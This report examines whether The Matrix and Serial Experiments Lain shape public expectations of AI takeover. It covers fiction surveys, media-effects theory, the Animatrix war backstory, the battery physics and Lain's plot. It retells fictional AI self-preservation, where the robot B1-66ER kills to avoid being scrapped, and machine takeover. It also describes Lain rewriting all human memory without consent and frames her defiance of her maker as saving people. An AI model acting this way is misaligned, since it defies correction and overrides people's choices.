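# The Matrix, Serial Experiments Lain and public expectations of machine takeover

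## Stories about intelligent machines and how they might shape opinion

In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines have beaten humanity in a war and hold most people captive. In the television series *Serial Experiments Lain* (1998), a program lives as a schoolgirl while a computer network spreads into the physical world. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) in culture suspect that stories like these affect what the public expects of real machines, including whether people expect a machine takeover. A takeover here means a lasting loss of human control over the world to artificial systems, either by force or gradually. The evidence is much better for the film. Pollsters have named *The Matrix* in opinion surveys, while most of what we know about the influence of *Lain* comes from critics and fans.

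The Wachowskis wrote and directed *The Matrix*, which opened in the United States in March 1999. Its hero, a programmer and hacker known as Neo, learns that the city he lives in is a simulation. The real year is about 2199. In the 21st century, humanity lost a war against AI it had created, and the machines now grow people in pods, draw energy from their bodies and keep their minds in a shared simulation called the Matrix. A few free humans live underground and enter the simulation to release others, while programs called Agents hunt them. The war is still going on at the end of the first film and reaches a truce in the sequels.

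*Serial Experiments Lain* is a thirteen-episode Japanese animated series that TV Tokyo broadcast from July to September 1998. Ryūtarō Nakamura directed it and Chiaki J. Konaka wrote it. Lain Iwakura is a withdrawn fourteen-year-old in suburban Tokyo. After a classmate kills herself, Lain receives messages in which the dead girl claims that she gave up only her body and lives on in the Wired, a global communications network similar to the internet. As Lain spends more time there, the border between the Wired and the physical world begins to break down. Masami Eiri, a man who has moved his own mind into the network and calls himself its god, wants the two worlds to merge. Lain discovers that she is a program in human form, made to bring about the merger. She finally restores the border and erases everyone's memory of her.

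### The rebellion story before *The Matrix*

*The Matrix* belongs to a long tradition of stories about machine rebellion, a form of takeover in which machines knowingly turn against the people they served. Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.* (1920) set the pattern and introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, forced labour. Čapek's robots are workers of synthetic flesh, cheap enough that the whole world economy comes to depend on them. They revolt, storm the factory that makes them and kill everyone in it except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. In the last act two robots fall in love and inherit the earth. Čapek meant this ending to be hopeful and was disappointed that critics found the play pessimistic, though the English version they knew had cut much of that act.

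*Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) traces the machine-rebellion plot through the twentieth century and connects each version to its historical period. *R.U.R.* dates from a time of bitter industrial conflict. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the spaceship computer HAL turns from helpful assistant to murderer, came out of the Cold War. *The Terminator* (1984), in which the AI system Skynet sets out to exterminate humanity to preserve itself, appeared alongside the personal computer and the politics of the Reagan years. *The Matrix* followed as the internet was growing fast. In Goode's account, these stories all feature a machine that becomes conscious and breaks out of the function its makers gave it. Friendly machines such as Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* also found large audiences, but Cave and Dihal, in *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines* (2018), still judge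 rebellion the most potent fear about AI.

It is not obvious what viewers learn from stories of machine takeover. Critics often read tales of robot revolt as parables about slavery or class, and Goode treats the machine in *The Matrix* both as a literal AI and as a stand-in for economic and cultural conformity. A viewer could come away more critical of office work without changing their opinion of computers. Anyone who claims that the film teaches people to fear AI has to assume that viewers took it at least partly literally.

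Napier (2002), in *When the Machines Stop*, compares *Lain* with E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which people live underground in separate rooms, connected by a worldwide communication system, and avoid meeting face to face. They begin to die because the Machine they depend on for everything breaks down, not because it attacks them. Napier sees a similar anxiety in *Lain*, with the difference that the real sky is still there when Forster's Machine stops, while in *Lain* it is no longer clear what is real.

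### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted what they found into four pairs, each a hope and a parallel fear. Their classification helps to show how far apart *The Matrix* and *Serial Experiments Lain* are.

| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
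| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: AI gives power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

In each pair, the same machine can fulfil the hope while people control it and realise the fear once they no longer do. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, an article on the research programme behind this work, describes many AI stories as centred on a tool that people cannot master or that acquires its own agency. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal also applied the categories outside literary study in *Scary Robots*, where they presented eight common narratives, four optimistic and four pessimistic, to a representative sample of the British public.

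Placing the two works in the scheme takes some interpretation. *The Matrix* falls most clearly under dominance and uprising, because its humans made the machines, fought them and lost. It also touches on gratification, since one member of the rebel crew betrays the others for the chance to return to the comforts of the simulation.

*Lain* fits two other pairs. Immortality and inhumanity appear in the first episode, when a dead classmate says she has shed her body, and return when Lain can no longer tell whether she is a person or, as Eiri puts it, "software". Gratification and alienation run through her home life. Her father tells her, as he leaves her, that she is not alone if she connects to the Wired. For Napier, the series captures how electronic media disconnect the body from the self. *Lain* also contains some dominance, but it is sought by Eiri, who began as a human engineer, and the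 program he wants to use never leads a revolt against humanity.

A survey question about whether machines will rise up against us could detect an effect of *The Matrix*. It would probably miss any effect of *Serial Experiments Lain* on its viewers, because the fears in that series concern loneliness and identity.

### How dark the films are, and which ones people remember

Rebellion may be the most potent fear about AI, but not the most common plot. Andrew Maynard's *AI movies may be less dystopian than we think* (2026), on the site Future of Being Human, examines 169 films from 1927 to 2026 in which AI is central to the plot, covering 31 countries and 21 languages. Maynard sorted the films into eight categories by the kind of future they depict, and separately by whether the AI comes across as a risk, a benefit, neutral or complex. Dystopia was the largest category at 32%, followed by "continuation"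 (a world much like the present with AI added) at 22% and "protopia" (gradual improvement) at 12%. The dystopian share has fallen over the century, and American films were the least dystopian among the five countries or regions compared.

Maynard acknowledges that the categories are subjective and that another coder could sort the films differently, although he checked the results for robustness. His research assistant was Claude Code, an AI coding agent he calls "not-always-reliable", which also produced most of the charts. He says that he assessed the work at every step, has posted the data for others to examine and does not present the result as publication-quality research. The choice of films adds further uncertainty. Peiro, Loup and Aroles searched the Internet Movie Database for films dealing with AI and arrived at 113.

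Maynard counts a future as dystopian when people suffer in a degraded world but remain its protagonists. Films in which AI defeats, displaces or contains humanity go into a separate category, "supersession". The 32% figure therefore excludes some films with dark futures, and these may include many takeover stories. *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people captive in pods, would fit supersession at least as well as dystopia.

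A different method produced a darker result. For Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a data blogger trained a model to classify any AI characters in more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries as friend or foe. The AI was a villain about half the time, a proportion that had barely changed in seventy years, while the share of mainstream films with an AI character had risen to nearly 15% in the present decade. The two results are compatible because a film with a villainous AI can still show an ordinary future if the hero wins.

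Both counts give every film equal weight, but as Maynard himself points out, a dystopian blockbuster probably has far more influence than a small independent film. *The Matrix* took more than $460 million at the box office and won four Academy Awards. Press coverage then makes famous films more famous, because a journalist who needs a quick image of dangerous AI will choose one that readers already know. Goode notes how often the press brings up the Terminator films, using Skynet sometimes as a serious warning and sometimes to mock people who worry, and even the mockery keeps the name familiar. The pleasure of the genre may also help; Beth Singler, one of the University of Cambridge researchers, remarks that "dystopia can be fun". It is therefore plausible that a handful of films stand in for the whole genre in people's minds, although box office takings and press mentions measure attention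 and are only indirect evidence of what people remember.

### Three ways a story could change an answer

Psychologists and media researchers have several accounts of how a film such as *The Matrix* could make its viewers more worried about machine takeover. These accounts differ in what they imply about a single famous film.

Cultivation is the theory that repeated exposure to the same portrayals moves people's picture of reality towards them. George Gerbner developed it in research on American television, where researchers usually tested it by comparing heavy viewers with light ones. The effect, if real, builds up slowly and comes more from all the stories people watch than from any one of them. According to this theory, *The Matrix* matters mainly as another repetition of a familiar plot. *Lain*, an unusual story, should have little effect of this kind unless viewers also watch many similar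 works.

Absorption in a story, called narrative transportation, is thought to make the story's messages more persuasive. An absorbed viewer has less attention for objections and may feel strongly about what happens to the characters. A single film could therefore be enough to shift someone's opinion, and the size of an audience doesn't show how strongly each person is affected. A small group of devoted *Lain* viewers might each be changed more than people in a much larger group who half-watched *The Matrix*.

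Priming means bringing a subject to mind just before a question, to see whether the answer changes. If a pollster mentions the Terminator and then asks about the dangers of AI, some respondents may answer with the Terminator in mind. That would affect the poll, but it need not reflect any lasting belief, and the effect could be gone by the next day. Priming can also work on someone who knows the film only by reputation.

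### Does fiction lead opinion or follow it?

In all of those mechanisms, the story influences the viewer, but fiction and opinion can also match for other reasons. *AI as We Describe It* (2025), a study of how public discourse represents language models, reviews earlier research in which public attitudes to new technology appear to mirror the stance of the news media. This resemblance alone does not show which changed first, and the paper describes media as both reflecting and shaping what people think.

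There are three possible explanations for a link between fiction and public opinion about AI. Fiction may shape opinion, so that people fear a machine uprising because they have watched so many on screen. Fiction may reflect opinion, with writers and studios drawing on fears the public already has. Or people may choose fiction that suits opinions they already hold, so that the audience is made up of those who already worry about AI or are fascinated by it.

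A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations, because each would account for viewers of *The Matrix* being more worried than other people. Finding no difference would not settle the question either. Science fiction fans may already be unusually fond of technology, so a film that made them more anxious might only bring them level with everyone else. Adjusting for age, education and interest in technology helps, but only with the differences the pollster measured.

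Experiments provide the most direct evidence that stories shape opinion. Researchers randomly assign people to watch either a film about hostile AI or something unrelated, then compare their views on AI. Because assignment is random, prior taste cannot explain a difference between the groups. Such experiments usually measure a short-term reaction to one clip, which might be priming, so a convincing study would ask again weeks later. *The Matrix* is also difficult to test this way because many participants in the comparison group will already have seen it or absorbed its plot second-hand. *Serial Experiments Lain* would have less of this problem, since fewer people know it.

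If public worry rises before films turn darker, the films are probably reflecting the public mood. Goode's pairing of each film with the technology of its day is weak evidence for this, because a critic looking back can find a matching anxiety for almost any film. Production schedules also complicate the comparison. Warner Bros. had *The Matrix* under contract in 1994, five years before its release, so any public mood that shaped the idea was that of the early 1990s. Stat Significant reports a steady share of AI villains, which is hard to square with a simple account in which films either shape public fear or reflect it. If fear of AI has changed a good deal over seventy years while the share of villains has not, that share neither drove the fear nor tracked it, though the growing number of AI films could still have done either.

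Researchers can test the last explanation, that viewers choose what suits them, by questioning the same people repeatedly in a panel study. A panel can show whether people who went to see a film were already more worried before it came out, and whether their views changed more than those of people who stayed at home. An experiment can also test this by letting some participants pick their own film and assigning one to the rest. If the people who choose differ from the others before the film starts, selection is at work. Any change among people who had no choice can be attributed to the film.

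## The Matrix: a war with machines that ends in a truce

Any test of whether *The Matrix* changed people's opinions depends on what they could have learned from it, and the 1999 film contains little about how the machines won. Almost all of it comes in one speech by Morpheus, the rebel captain who frees Neo. He explains that in the early 21st century humanity celebrated the creation of AI, a single consciousness that produced a race of machines. A war followed, and he admits in the transcript at Scraps from the Loft, *The Matrix (1999)*, that "We don't know who struck first, us or them." He does know that humans "scorched the sky" to cut off the machines' solar power, expecting them to fail without it. He has also seen the fields where the machines grow people for energy, and has watched them liquefy the dead to feed the living.

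Morpheus never explains what the two sides were fighting about, and he isn't sure what year it is. In a 1999 online chat with fans, excerpted on a blog as *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), the Wachowskis said they had written the history behind his speech in some detail and would like to tell it as an anime series. Part of it came out the same year on the film's official website, in a comic that uses invented press reports to tell of a household robot on trial for murder. Barr annotates the comic in *Bits and Pieces of Information*. The core of the backstory is therefore as old as the film, not a later addition meant to make the machines more sympathetic.

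### How the war began

They got their anime in 2003. *The Second Renaissance*, a two-part short of about twenty minutes, belongs to *The Animatrix*, a collection of nine animated films that Warner released on home video. Mahiro Maeda directed it from the Wachowskis' story. The Matrix 101's *The Animatrix*, a fan guide, has one of the fuller summaries. As a chain of causes, the plot runs like this:

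1. Humans build intelligent robots as servants. The robots are content to serve, while their owners grow idle and vain.
2. In 2090 a domestic robot called B1-66ER learns that its owner plans to scrap it. It kills him and the mechanic who has come to deactivate it. At its trial it pleads self-defence and explains that it did not want to die. The prosecution argues that owners may destroy their property, and the court agrees.
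3. Robots and human sympathisers protest. Governments respond by ordering the destruction of all robots, and kill some of the sympathisers too.
4. The surviving robots found their own state, Zero One, in the desert. Its factories outcompete everyone else's, and the human economies collapse.
5. Human governments plan a blockade. Zero One's ambassadors go to the United Nations with a request for membership and a plan for peaceful relations. The United Nations turns them down.
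6. Humans attack Zero One with nuclear weapons. Heat and radiation do the machines little harm, and they begin to conquer one country after another.
7. Human commanders darken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines keep winning.
8. By experimenting on captives, the machines discover that they can draw energy from human bodies. They demand that the defeated hand themselves over, put them in pods and run the simulation to keep them quiet.

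Between the first killing and the start of the war, humans make nearly every decision to use force. A different verdict might have prevented the purge, and admitting the machines to the United Nations might have prevented the war. The Wachowskis also chose historical parallels that favour the robots. In the comic, as Barr notes, the defence lawyer compares the case to *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 decision in which the US Supreme Court ruled that Black people could not be citizens. The short shows robots hauling loads like the slaves who supposedly built the pyramids, and a mob beating a robot shaped like a woman as she cries that she is real. Its narrator opens with a parody of Genesis, quoted on Matrix Wiki, in which man makes the machine in his own likeness and becomes "the architect of his own demise".

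The machines are not innocent. They torture prisoners in the name of research, and at the surrender ceremony their representative signs the document and then detonates a nuclear bomb, destroying New York and killing the last human leaders. They had already won, so self-defence cannot excuse the bomb or the farming of the survivors. The Matrix 101 sides firmly with the machines after the first part but finds them disturbing by the end of the second. Cyberpunk Matrix's *The Second Renaissance* quotes the narrator's plea for mercy "on man and machine for their sins".

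Fans disagree about whose account the short presents. The Matrix 101 and Matrix Wiki treat it as a file from the archives of Zion, the last free human city, while other summaries make it the machines' own record. A human record would be an admission of guilt, but one kept by the machines could be a victor's excuse. If the file is from Zion, it is also odd that Morpheus, a captain from the city, doesn't know who struck first.

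The story is also only partly one of machine rebellion. B1-66ER turns on the owner it serves, but the machines of Zero One have already left human service when they go to war. They gain power by selling better products, then fight after humans bomb them. In the short, the bombing takes place in 2148, though summaries of the film tend to put the war in the 21st century. Morpheus dates only the invention of AI.

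### From truce to cooperation

In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), the Architect, the program that designed the simulation, tells Neo that a small minority of people always reject it. The machines let these people escape to Zion, then destroy the city when it grows too large and let a few survivors rebuild it. They have done this five times. Morpheus was wrong about the resistance as well as the date, because the resistance is part of how the machines stay in control.

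In *The Matrix Revolutions*, released the same year, the machines lose control of Agent Smith, the program that hunted Neo in the first film. Smith copies himself over every person and program in the simulation, and the machines cannot remove him. Neo travels to their city and offers to stop Smith in return for peace. Neo lets Smith copy himself over him, which gives the machines a way to delete every copy, and he appears to die in the process. The machines call off their attack on Zion. The Architect promises that they will release anyone who wants to leave the simulation, though he doubts that the peace will last.

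Neo gets the truce because the machines need his help against Smith, so the two sides don't have to like each other or agree about the past. The terms are very unequal, since most of humanity stays in the pods without knowing there is a choice. This falls short of coexistence, a settled state in which humans and artificial minds share a world without either ruling or destroying the other.

The sequels make individual programs easier to sympathise with. Some are even refugees, which viewers of the first film would not have expected. Early in *Revolutions*, Neo meets two programs who are smuggling their daughter, Sati, into the simulation. Wheeler (2017) notes in *Why are Humans used as Batteries (a power source) in the Matrix?* that the machines have a law that every program must have a purpose, and they delete those that don't. Sati has no purpose, and her father says that his love for her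 is not enough where they come from.

Lana Wachowski directed *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021) without her sister. Screen Rant notes that it takes place sixty years after the truce. Power shortages have led the machines to fight each other, and some have joined the humans. In a new city, Io, people and machines live together and grow real fruit from code taken from the simulation. A program version of Morpheus and a grown-up Sati help to rescue Neo and his partner Trinity. Machines still rule the rest of the world, and a new program, the Analyst, keeps most people inside a more productive simulation.

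*Matriculated*, another of the *Animatrix* shorts, is less hopeful. Human rebels capture a machine and connect it to a pleasant simulation of their own, hoping it will choose their side. It does, and briefly saves the life of one of its captors, Alexa. As she is dying, it connects them both to the simulation so they can be together. Alexa realises that she is trapped there with it and screams.

### The version people repeat

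Retellings of the film usually leave out both the blame and the truce. The American Society of Cinematographers' website quotes Bill Pope, the film's cinematographer, as saying that AI took over the world and that humans then blacked out the sun to regain control. Pope puts the takeover first, which makes darkening the sky an act of resistance. Morpheus does not claim that events happened in this order. Filmsite's summary describes the Earth as "scorched" without naming who did it. Probst, introducing the film to readers in April 1999, grouped it with *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* as a technophobic film for a public worried that computers would crash at the millennium.

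Three examples cannot establish how most viewers remember the story, but it is plausible that the short version would spread. The trial of B1-66ER appeared in a comic and on a home-video release, which far fewer people saw than the film. Audience size makes it harder to explain why the truce is left out, because *Revolutions* took about $427 million at the box office, not far behind the first film. A more likely reason is that the first film works well by itself and ends while the war is still going on. *Resurrections*, which has the most cooperation between humans and machines, took $160 million against a budget of $190 million.

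A researcher who asks about *The Matrix* may therefore have a different story in mind from the person who answers. Someone who has seen only the first film will think of the machines as captors, while a fan who knows the whole story might reasonably conclude that people should treat intelligent machines better. Researchers cannot distinguish between these two viewers in most of the opinion surveys discussed later in this report.

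### Why people make bad batteries

Viewers have attacked the last link in the chain, the farming of humans for energy, more than any other. An adult who eats about 2,000 kilocalories a day and keeps a steady weight gives off the same amount of energy, nearly all of it as heat. At 4,184 joules per kilocalorie, that is about 8.4 million joules a day. Spread over 86,400 seconds, it averages roughly 97 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. In British thermal units (BTUs), the unit Morpheus uses, it is around 7,900 a day, within the range of 6,000 to 10,000 that Wheeler quotes from a film writer.

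Morpheus says the human body produces over 25,000 BTUs of heat. WhatCulture's *The Matrix* makes the fair complaint that he gives no unit of time. The figure's meaning depends entirely on which unit the reader supplies.

| Time taken to give off 25,000 BTUs | Average power | Compared with a real person |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7,300 watts | 75 times as much |
| One day | 305 watts | About 3 times as much |
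| Just over three days | 97 watts | The same |

His other comparison, with a 120-volt battery, has a similar problem. Voltage does not measure energy, and a small battery can have the same voltage as a huge one.

The scheme would fail even with a better number, because the energy a person gives off as heat or movement comes from food, apart from what the body draws from its own reserves. The machines would have to supply at least as much energy as they collected, plus the energy needed for the pods, the robots that tend them and the simulation.

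The machines could not turn all of this heat into electricity either. Body heat is a poor source of electricity because a body is only slightly warmer than its surroundings. With a body at 37 °C and a room at 20 °C, thermodynamics limits even a perfect engine to converting about 5.5% of the heat, or some 5 watts per person. Surroundings at 0 °C would raise the limit to about 12%, but the machines would then have to keep their captives warm.

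Feeding the dead to the living could supply only about a quarter of one per cent of the food the humans need. A 70-kilogram body with 10 kilograms of fat and 10 of protein contains about 130,000 kilocalories, enough to feed one person for two months. Over a seventy-year life, the same person eats roughly 51 million. The rest of the food would need another source, but Game Rant points out that the machines cannot grow crops on an Earth without sunlight.

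Morpheus also mentions another energy source, "a form of fusion", which makes the humans unnecessary. If the machines have enough fusion power to grow food for people, they would get more energy by using it directly, as Brotherton (2009) argued. Wheeler adds that cows would be better livestock, since they eat only plants and don't rebel.

Wheeler also defends the plot by speculating that the machines called humans a power source to avoid a civil war. In his account, the machines' law that anything without a purpose must be eliminated applied to humans after the war. Some machines would have wanted to obey it, while others would have refused to exterminate former allies and prisoners who had surrendered. This label gave every human a purpose, so the machines could keep them alive. Nothing in the films confirms this, but it fits Agent Smith's remark in the first film that the machines originally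 designed the simulation as a perfect world where nobody would suffer.

The trial, the blockade and the war could all still happen as they do in the short. The objection undermines only the machines' reason for keeping the defeated humans alive, so a viewer has to look for another motive, such as mercy, revenge or a wish to control people for its own sake.

### Did an early script use human brains as processors?

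Many fans believe that the Wachowskis had a better explanation in an early script, where the machines used human brains as computer processors, and that a studio executive had the processors changed to batteries because audiences would not understand. The evidence for this is poor. Game Rant reports that the Wachowskis have said they planned a human neural network, but it gives no interview or date and describes the studio's motive as a rumour. Wheeler treats the whole account as rumour, and neither source presents a draft of the script.

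The idea could have reached fans from elsewhere. In 1999, the official website published "Goliath", a short story by the novelist Neil Gaiman. Its hero seems to believe that the people in the pods serve as memory chips for a worldwide computer, according to Barr's *Goliath*, another set of notes from the same fan site. The screenwriter August, who thought the energy plot made no sense, independently proposed using humans as processors instead. A reader of either version could easily have remembered it later as the original plan.

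Gaiman's story might also support the claim, because he wrote it for the film's website and may have worked from an early script or a conversation with the Wachowskis. That is only a guess, and the processor script is best regarded as unproven until somebody produces a draft or a dated statement.

### The red pill without the machines

The part of the film that spread most widely is the choice Morpheus offers Neo between two pills. If Neo takes the blue pill, he will wake up in bed and believe whatever he likes. If he takes the red pill, he will learn the truth. A similar image appeared earlier in *Total Recall* (1990), where a man offers the hero a red pill that he says will wake him from a dream, though he may be lying.

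"Red pill" became a political phrase years after the film. Curtis Yarvin, a software engineer who blogged against democracy as Mencius Moldbug, published an essay in 2007 that offered readers ten red pills. In 2012 Robert Fisher, later a state legislator in New Hampshire, started a Reddit forum called TheRedPill, whose members held that women dominate society and that feminism hides this. The forum had about 290,000 subscribers when Reddit restricted access to it in September 2018, and just over 400,000 by the following June. The far right borrowed the phrase from forums like this one, and Euronews (2025) says followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory also use it. To all of them, a "red-pilled" person has woken up to a truth that powerful people hide.

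In May 2020 Elon Musk urged his Twitter followers to take the red pill, and Ivanka Trump, then an adviser to her father, answered that she had. Lilly Wachowski swore at both of them. PinkNews' *The dark legacy of the Red Pill* (2021) reports that the writers of *Resurrections* thought about how to reclaim the red pill image, though one of them, Aleksandar Hemon, denied that they had set out to argue with the right. In that film the Analyst poses as Neo's therapist and prescribes him blue pills to suppress his memories.

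The machines are absent from these political uses of the phrase. Feminists, liberals or journalists replace them as the deceivers, and the sleeping majority are voters or husbands. The phrase's popularity is good evidence that the film gave people a way to talk about deception. But people can use it without having an opinion about AI, so its popularity is very little evidence of whether they expect a machine takeover.

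### The simulated world in philosophy

Philosophers also focused on the simulation rather than the war. Descartes asked in the 17th century how anyone could rule out an evil demon that feeds them false experiences, and the film gave teachers a modern version that their students had already seen. They usually use it to teach the sceptical argument that if you cannot tell that you are not in the Matrix, you cannot know that you have hands.

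David Chalmers rejected that lesson in "The Matrix as Metaphysics", an essay he wrote for the film's official website in 2003. He considers a person whose mind has always received its inputs from a computer simulation and sent its outputs back to it. Chalmers argues that this is a hypothesis about what the world is made of and leaves most ordinary beliefs true. The hypothesis combines three claims: beings outside physical space-time created it; physical processes consist of computation at the lowest level; and our minds lie outside physical space but interact with what is in it. None of these claims implies that tables don't exist. People went on believing in tables after physicists discovered that tables consist mostly of empty space between particles. Chalmers argues that people can also go on believing in tables if the particles turn out to consist of bits.

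Chalmers's argument depends on a person having spent their whole life in the simulation, because words such as "table" then get their meaning from the objects there. Someone who entered last week would still use "table" to mean the kind found outside, and would be mistaken in thinking they saw one. Neo grew up in a pod, so the argument applies to him. On this view, much of what he believed before he took the red pill was true, and Morpheus exaggerates when he calls the Matrix a dream world. Neo was still badly wrong about some things, including what year it was, and he didn't know that machines were holding him captive.

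In "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none that survive that long want to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. He does not claim to know which. Suppose that a fraction *p* of civilisations like ours survive that long and run an average of *N* such simulations each. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is *pN* / (*pN* + 1). With *p* at 1% and *N* at 1,000, that is 10/11, or about 91%. Bostrom assumes that a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious. Unlike the people in the film, his simulated people have no bodies in pods and so could not be unplugged, and the simulators may be our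 own descendants.

Some philosophers have asked whether Neo chose well. Russell Blackford doubts that every fully informed person should prefer physical reality to a good simulation, and thinks the films are unfairly biased against the machines and their world. The only major character in the first film who argues for the simulation is Cypher, a traitor who murders his friends so that he can return to it.

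### Fear of machines or suspicion of hidden control

Morpheus asks what the Matrix is and answers with one word, "Control". Earlier he tells Neo, who doesn't yet know what the Matrix is, that he can feel it when he goes to work, goes to church or pays his taxes. At that point neither Neo nor the audience knows that machines are involved. A first-time viewer senses that something is wrong with the world for more than half an hour before learning that AI is to blame.

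The Wachowskis' remarks support this. For years they avoided interpreting the films because they feared that whatever they said would become dogma. According to LearnOutLoud's *The Many Meanings of The Matrix*, when Lana Wachowski finally discussed the films' meaning in a recorded conversation, their questions included what it means to be human, what reality is and who is in control. In a 2012 interview, she said that she and her sister wanted audiences to go through the same shift as Neo, from a programmed world to one whose meaning he has to help construct. Neither statement contains a warning about AI.

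In 2020 Lilly Wachowski confirmed that she and her sister Lana had also intended the film as a story about being transgender. KQED notes that the red pill resembles the oestrogen tablets of the 1990s. In an early draft, the character Switch was a man in the real world and a woman in the simulation, but Keanu Reeves, who played Neo, thought the studio wasn't ready for that. In this reading, the machines' system of control is a metaphor for a society that assigns people an identity.

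In November 2025, Lilly Wachowski was asked about the political red pill and said that the right takes over left-wing ideas and changes them for propaganda (TheWrap, *‘Matrix’ Director Lilly Wachowski Isn’t Surprised MAGA Co-Opted the Red Pill*). In a longer extract at Gizmodo, she accepts that she cannot make every viewer believe what she intended. Her intention is therefore weak evidence of what people took from the film. She and the people she was criticising agree on the basic plot, in which a hidden power deceives everyone and a few wake up, but they disagree about who holds that power.

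The fear of machines remains, and journalists still used the film in 2026 as shorthand for a world ruled by machines. The pods probably contribute more to this use than the pills, because an image of machines farming people is hard to interpret any other way.

Suspicion of hidden control seems the more durable of the two, because it has survived in politics and philosophy without the machines. The two can also combine. Someone who left *The Matrix* wondering who was really in charge might distrust the companies that run AI systems far more than the systems themselves.

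## Serial Experiments Lain: a program living among people

Machines run the hidden system of control in *The Matrix*, whereas a dead engineer, Masami Eiri, is behind the one in *Serial Experiments Lain*, and the program he hopes to use ends up stopping him. This is hard to see because the series presents events out of order and mixes them with hallucinations, and Eiri doesn't introduce himself to Lain until the tenth of thirteen episodes. Sherman (2018) notes in *Serial Experiments Lain's Chiaki J. Konaka Discusses Writing Game, Anime's Stories* that many viewers struggle to follow the plot. The plot is simpler when its events are put in causal order.

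### Eiri's plan and how it fails

Eiri works for the computer maker Tachibana General Laboratories, where he leads the design of Protocol Seven, a new version of the rules machines follow to exchange data on the Wired. He believes that human evolution has stalled and that people keep their bodies only to satisfy physical desires. In a speech quoted in *Wired* magazine (Nguyen, 2017), he calls the network humanity's way out. He secretly adds code that lets him control the protocol, along with a copy of his own mind. Tachibana fires him, and he dies soon afterwards, apparently by suicide. The copy survives in the Wired and calls itself god. A group of hackers, the Knights of the Eastern Calculus, worships it and carries out its plans.

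Protocol Seven is supposed to use the Schumann resonances to link people's minds to the Wired without any device. These resonances are real. Lightning produces electromagnetic waves of very low frequency that travel round the Earth between the ground and the upper atmosphere. The lowest resonance is roughly 8 hertz, close to the number of times light could circle the planet in a second, about 7.5. Liu (2022), in *Serial Experiments Lain*, points out that the resonances happen to lie near the main frequencies of brainwaves. But a shared frequency doesn't let a brain send or receive thoughts, and waves of such low frequency could carry very little information. Liu considers the technical details irrelevant to the story. A viewer can reject the physics and still accept the rest of the plot, as with the human batteries in *The Matrix*.

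Eiri still needs Lain to remove the border between the Wired and the physical world. She lives in Tokyo with people she believes are her parents and sister. At a fan convention in Baltimore, the producer, Yasuyuki Ueda, said that their real job is to collect information and report to somebody in the background (transcribed in Eng, 2000, *Panel discussion with Yasuyuki Ueda and Yoshitoshi ABe*). Her father gives her a powerful computer and steers her towards the Wired, though he warns her not to confuse it with the real world.

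After the messages from her dead classmate, Chisa, Lain spends more and more time online. People there already know her, because other versions of her exist in the Wired, one of them bold and another malicious. Meanwhile, the border between the Wired and the physical world weakens. The Knights tamper with an online game until players can no longer tell it from life, and some of them die. A hacked traffic system causes crashes. A rumour about Lain's friend Alice and a teacher goes round the school, then another that Lain started it. Lain discovers that she can edit people's memories. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Serial Experiments Lain*, she erases the affair from everyone's memory except Alice's, and the sudden forgetting upsets Alice even more.

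Eiri now appears to Lain and claims to have created her. He bases his claim to be a god on having worshippers, so Lain publishes the Knights' names. Agents working for a Tachibana executive murder some of them, and others kill themselves. Eiri is unmoved and tells Lain that she is a program with a body she no longer needs.

In the twelfth episode the border starts to collapse, and Alice comes to Lain's house to find out what is happening. Eiri interrupts their conversation. When Lain denies that he is a god, he gives himself a monstrous body and attacks, and she crushes him with her computer equipment. Alice sees it all and is badly traumatised. Lain decides that she can repair the damage only by undoing everything, including herself, so she erases herself from every human memory and restores the border. *Layer 13*, lain.wiki's fan guide to the last episode, records that Chisa and Eiri are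 alive again. Years later Alice, now grown up, meets Lain, who still looks fourteen, and feels that she knows her from somewhere.

### A human wants power and a program refuses it

Eiri puts his code into a technical standard that everyone on the Wired will use, so he can reach them all without persuading them or defeating them by force. The story is closer to the danger of people using AI to seize power than to machine rebellion. Whether his victory would count as a machine takeover depends on whether he is still a man or has become a machine. By the time the series begins, he is a copy of a mind running on computers, so an artificial system would control the world if he won. But he formed his ambitions as a man, and his human followers carry them out.

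If Eiri made Lain, as he claims, she fails to do what he wanted. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended, and they usually treat it as the danger. In this story misalignment saves people, because the danger is Eiri's plan to merge the two worlds, which an obedient Lain would have carried out.

Her refusal is a weak safeguard for humanity, though, because it depends on her having someone who loves her. In Liu's reconstruction, Eiri planned to isolate Lain completely so that she would accept him as god, and he failed because Alice and the man playing her father still loved her. Nobody else comes close to stopping him. Tachibana wants to keep the worlds apart, but its agents only manage to kill some of Eiri's followers.

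Lain doesn't want to rule anyone, but she doesn't simply give up power either. She rewrites the memory of every person on Earth without asking them, and she changes who is alive. Her decision to expose the Knights gets people killed. Most of the characters are better off after the reset, and viewers may well approve of it, but the humans never find out about it. Afterwards Lain can watch Alice whenever she likes. This outcome is gentler than anything Eiri had in mind, but it isn't coexistence, because the humans don't know Lain is there.

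People suffer throughout the series, but there is no war. At the convention, Ueda explained two of the stranger cases. A player of the corrupted game runs in terror from a small girl who seems to be hunting him. Ueda said she is an ordinary child and the chase happens only in the man's perception. Lain's sister Mika gets stuck between the two worlds, and Ueda compared what she does and says afterward to a fax coming out of a machine while her real self is somewhere else.

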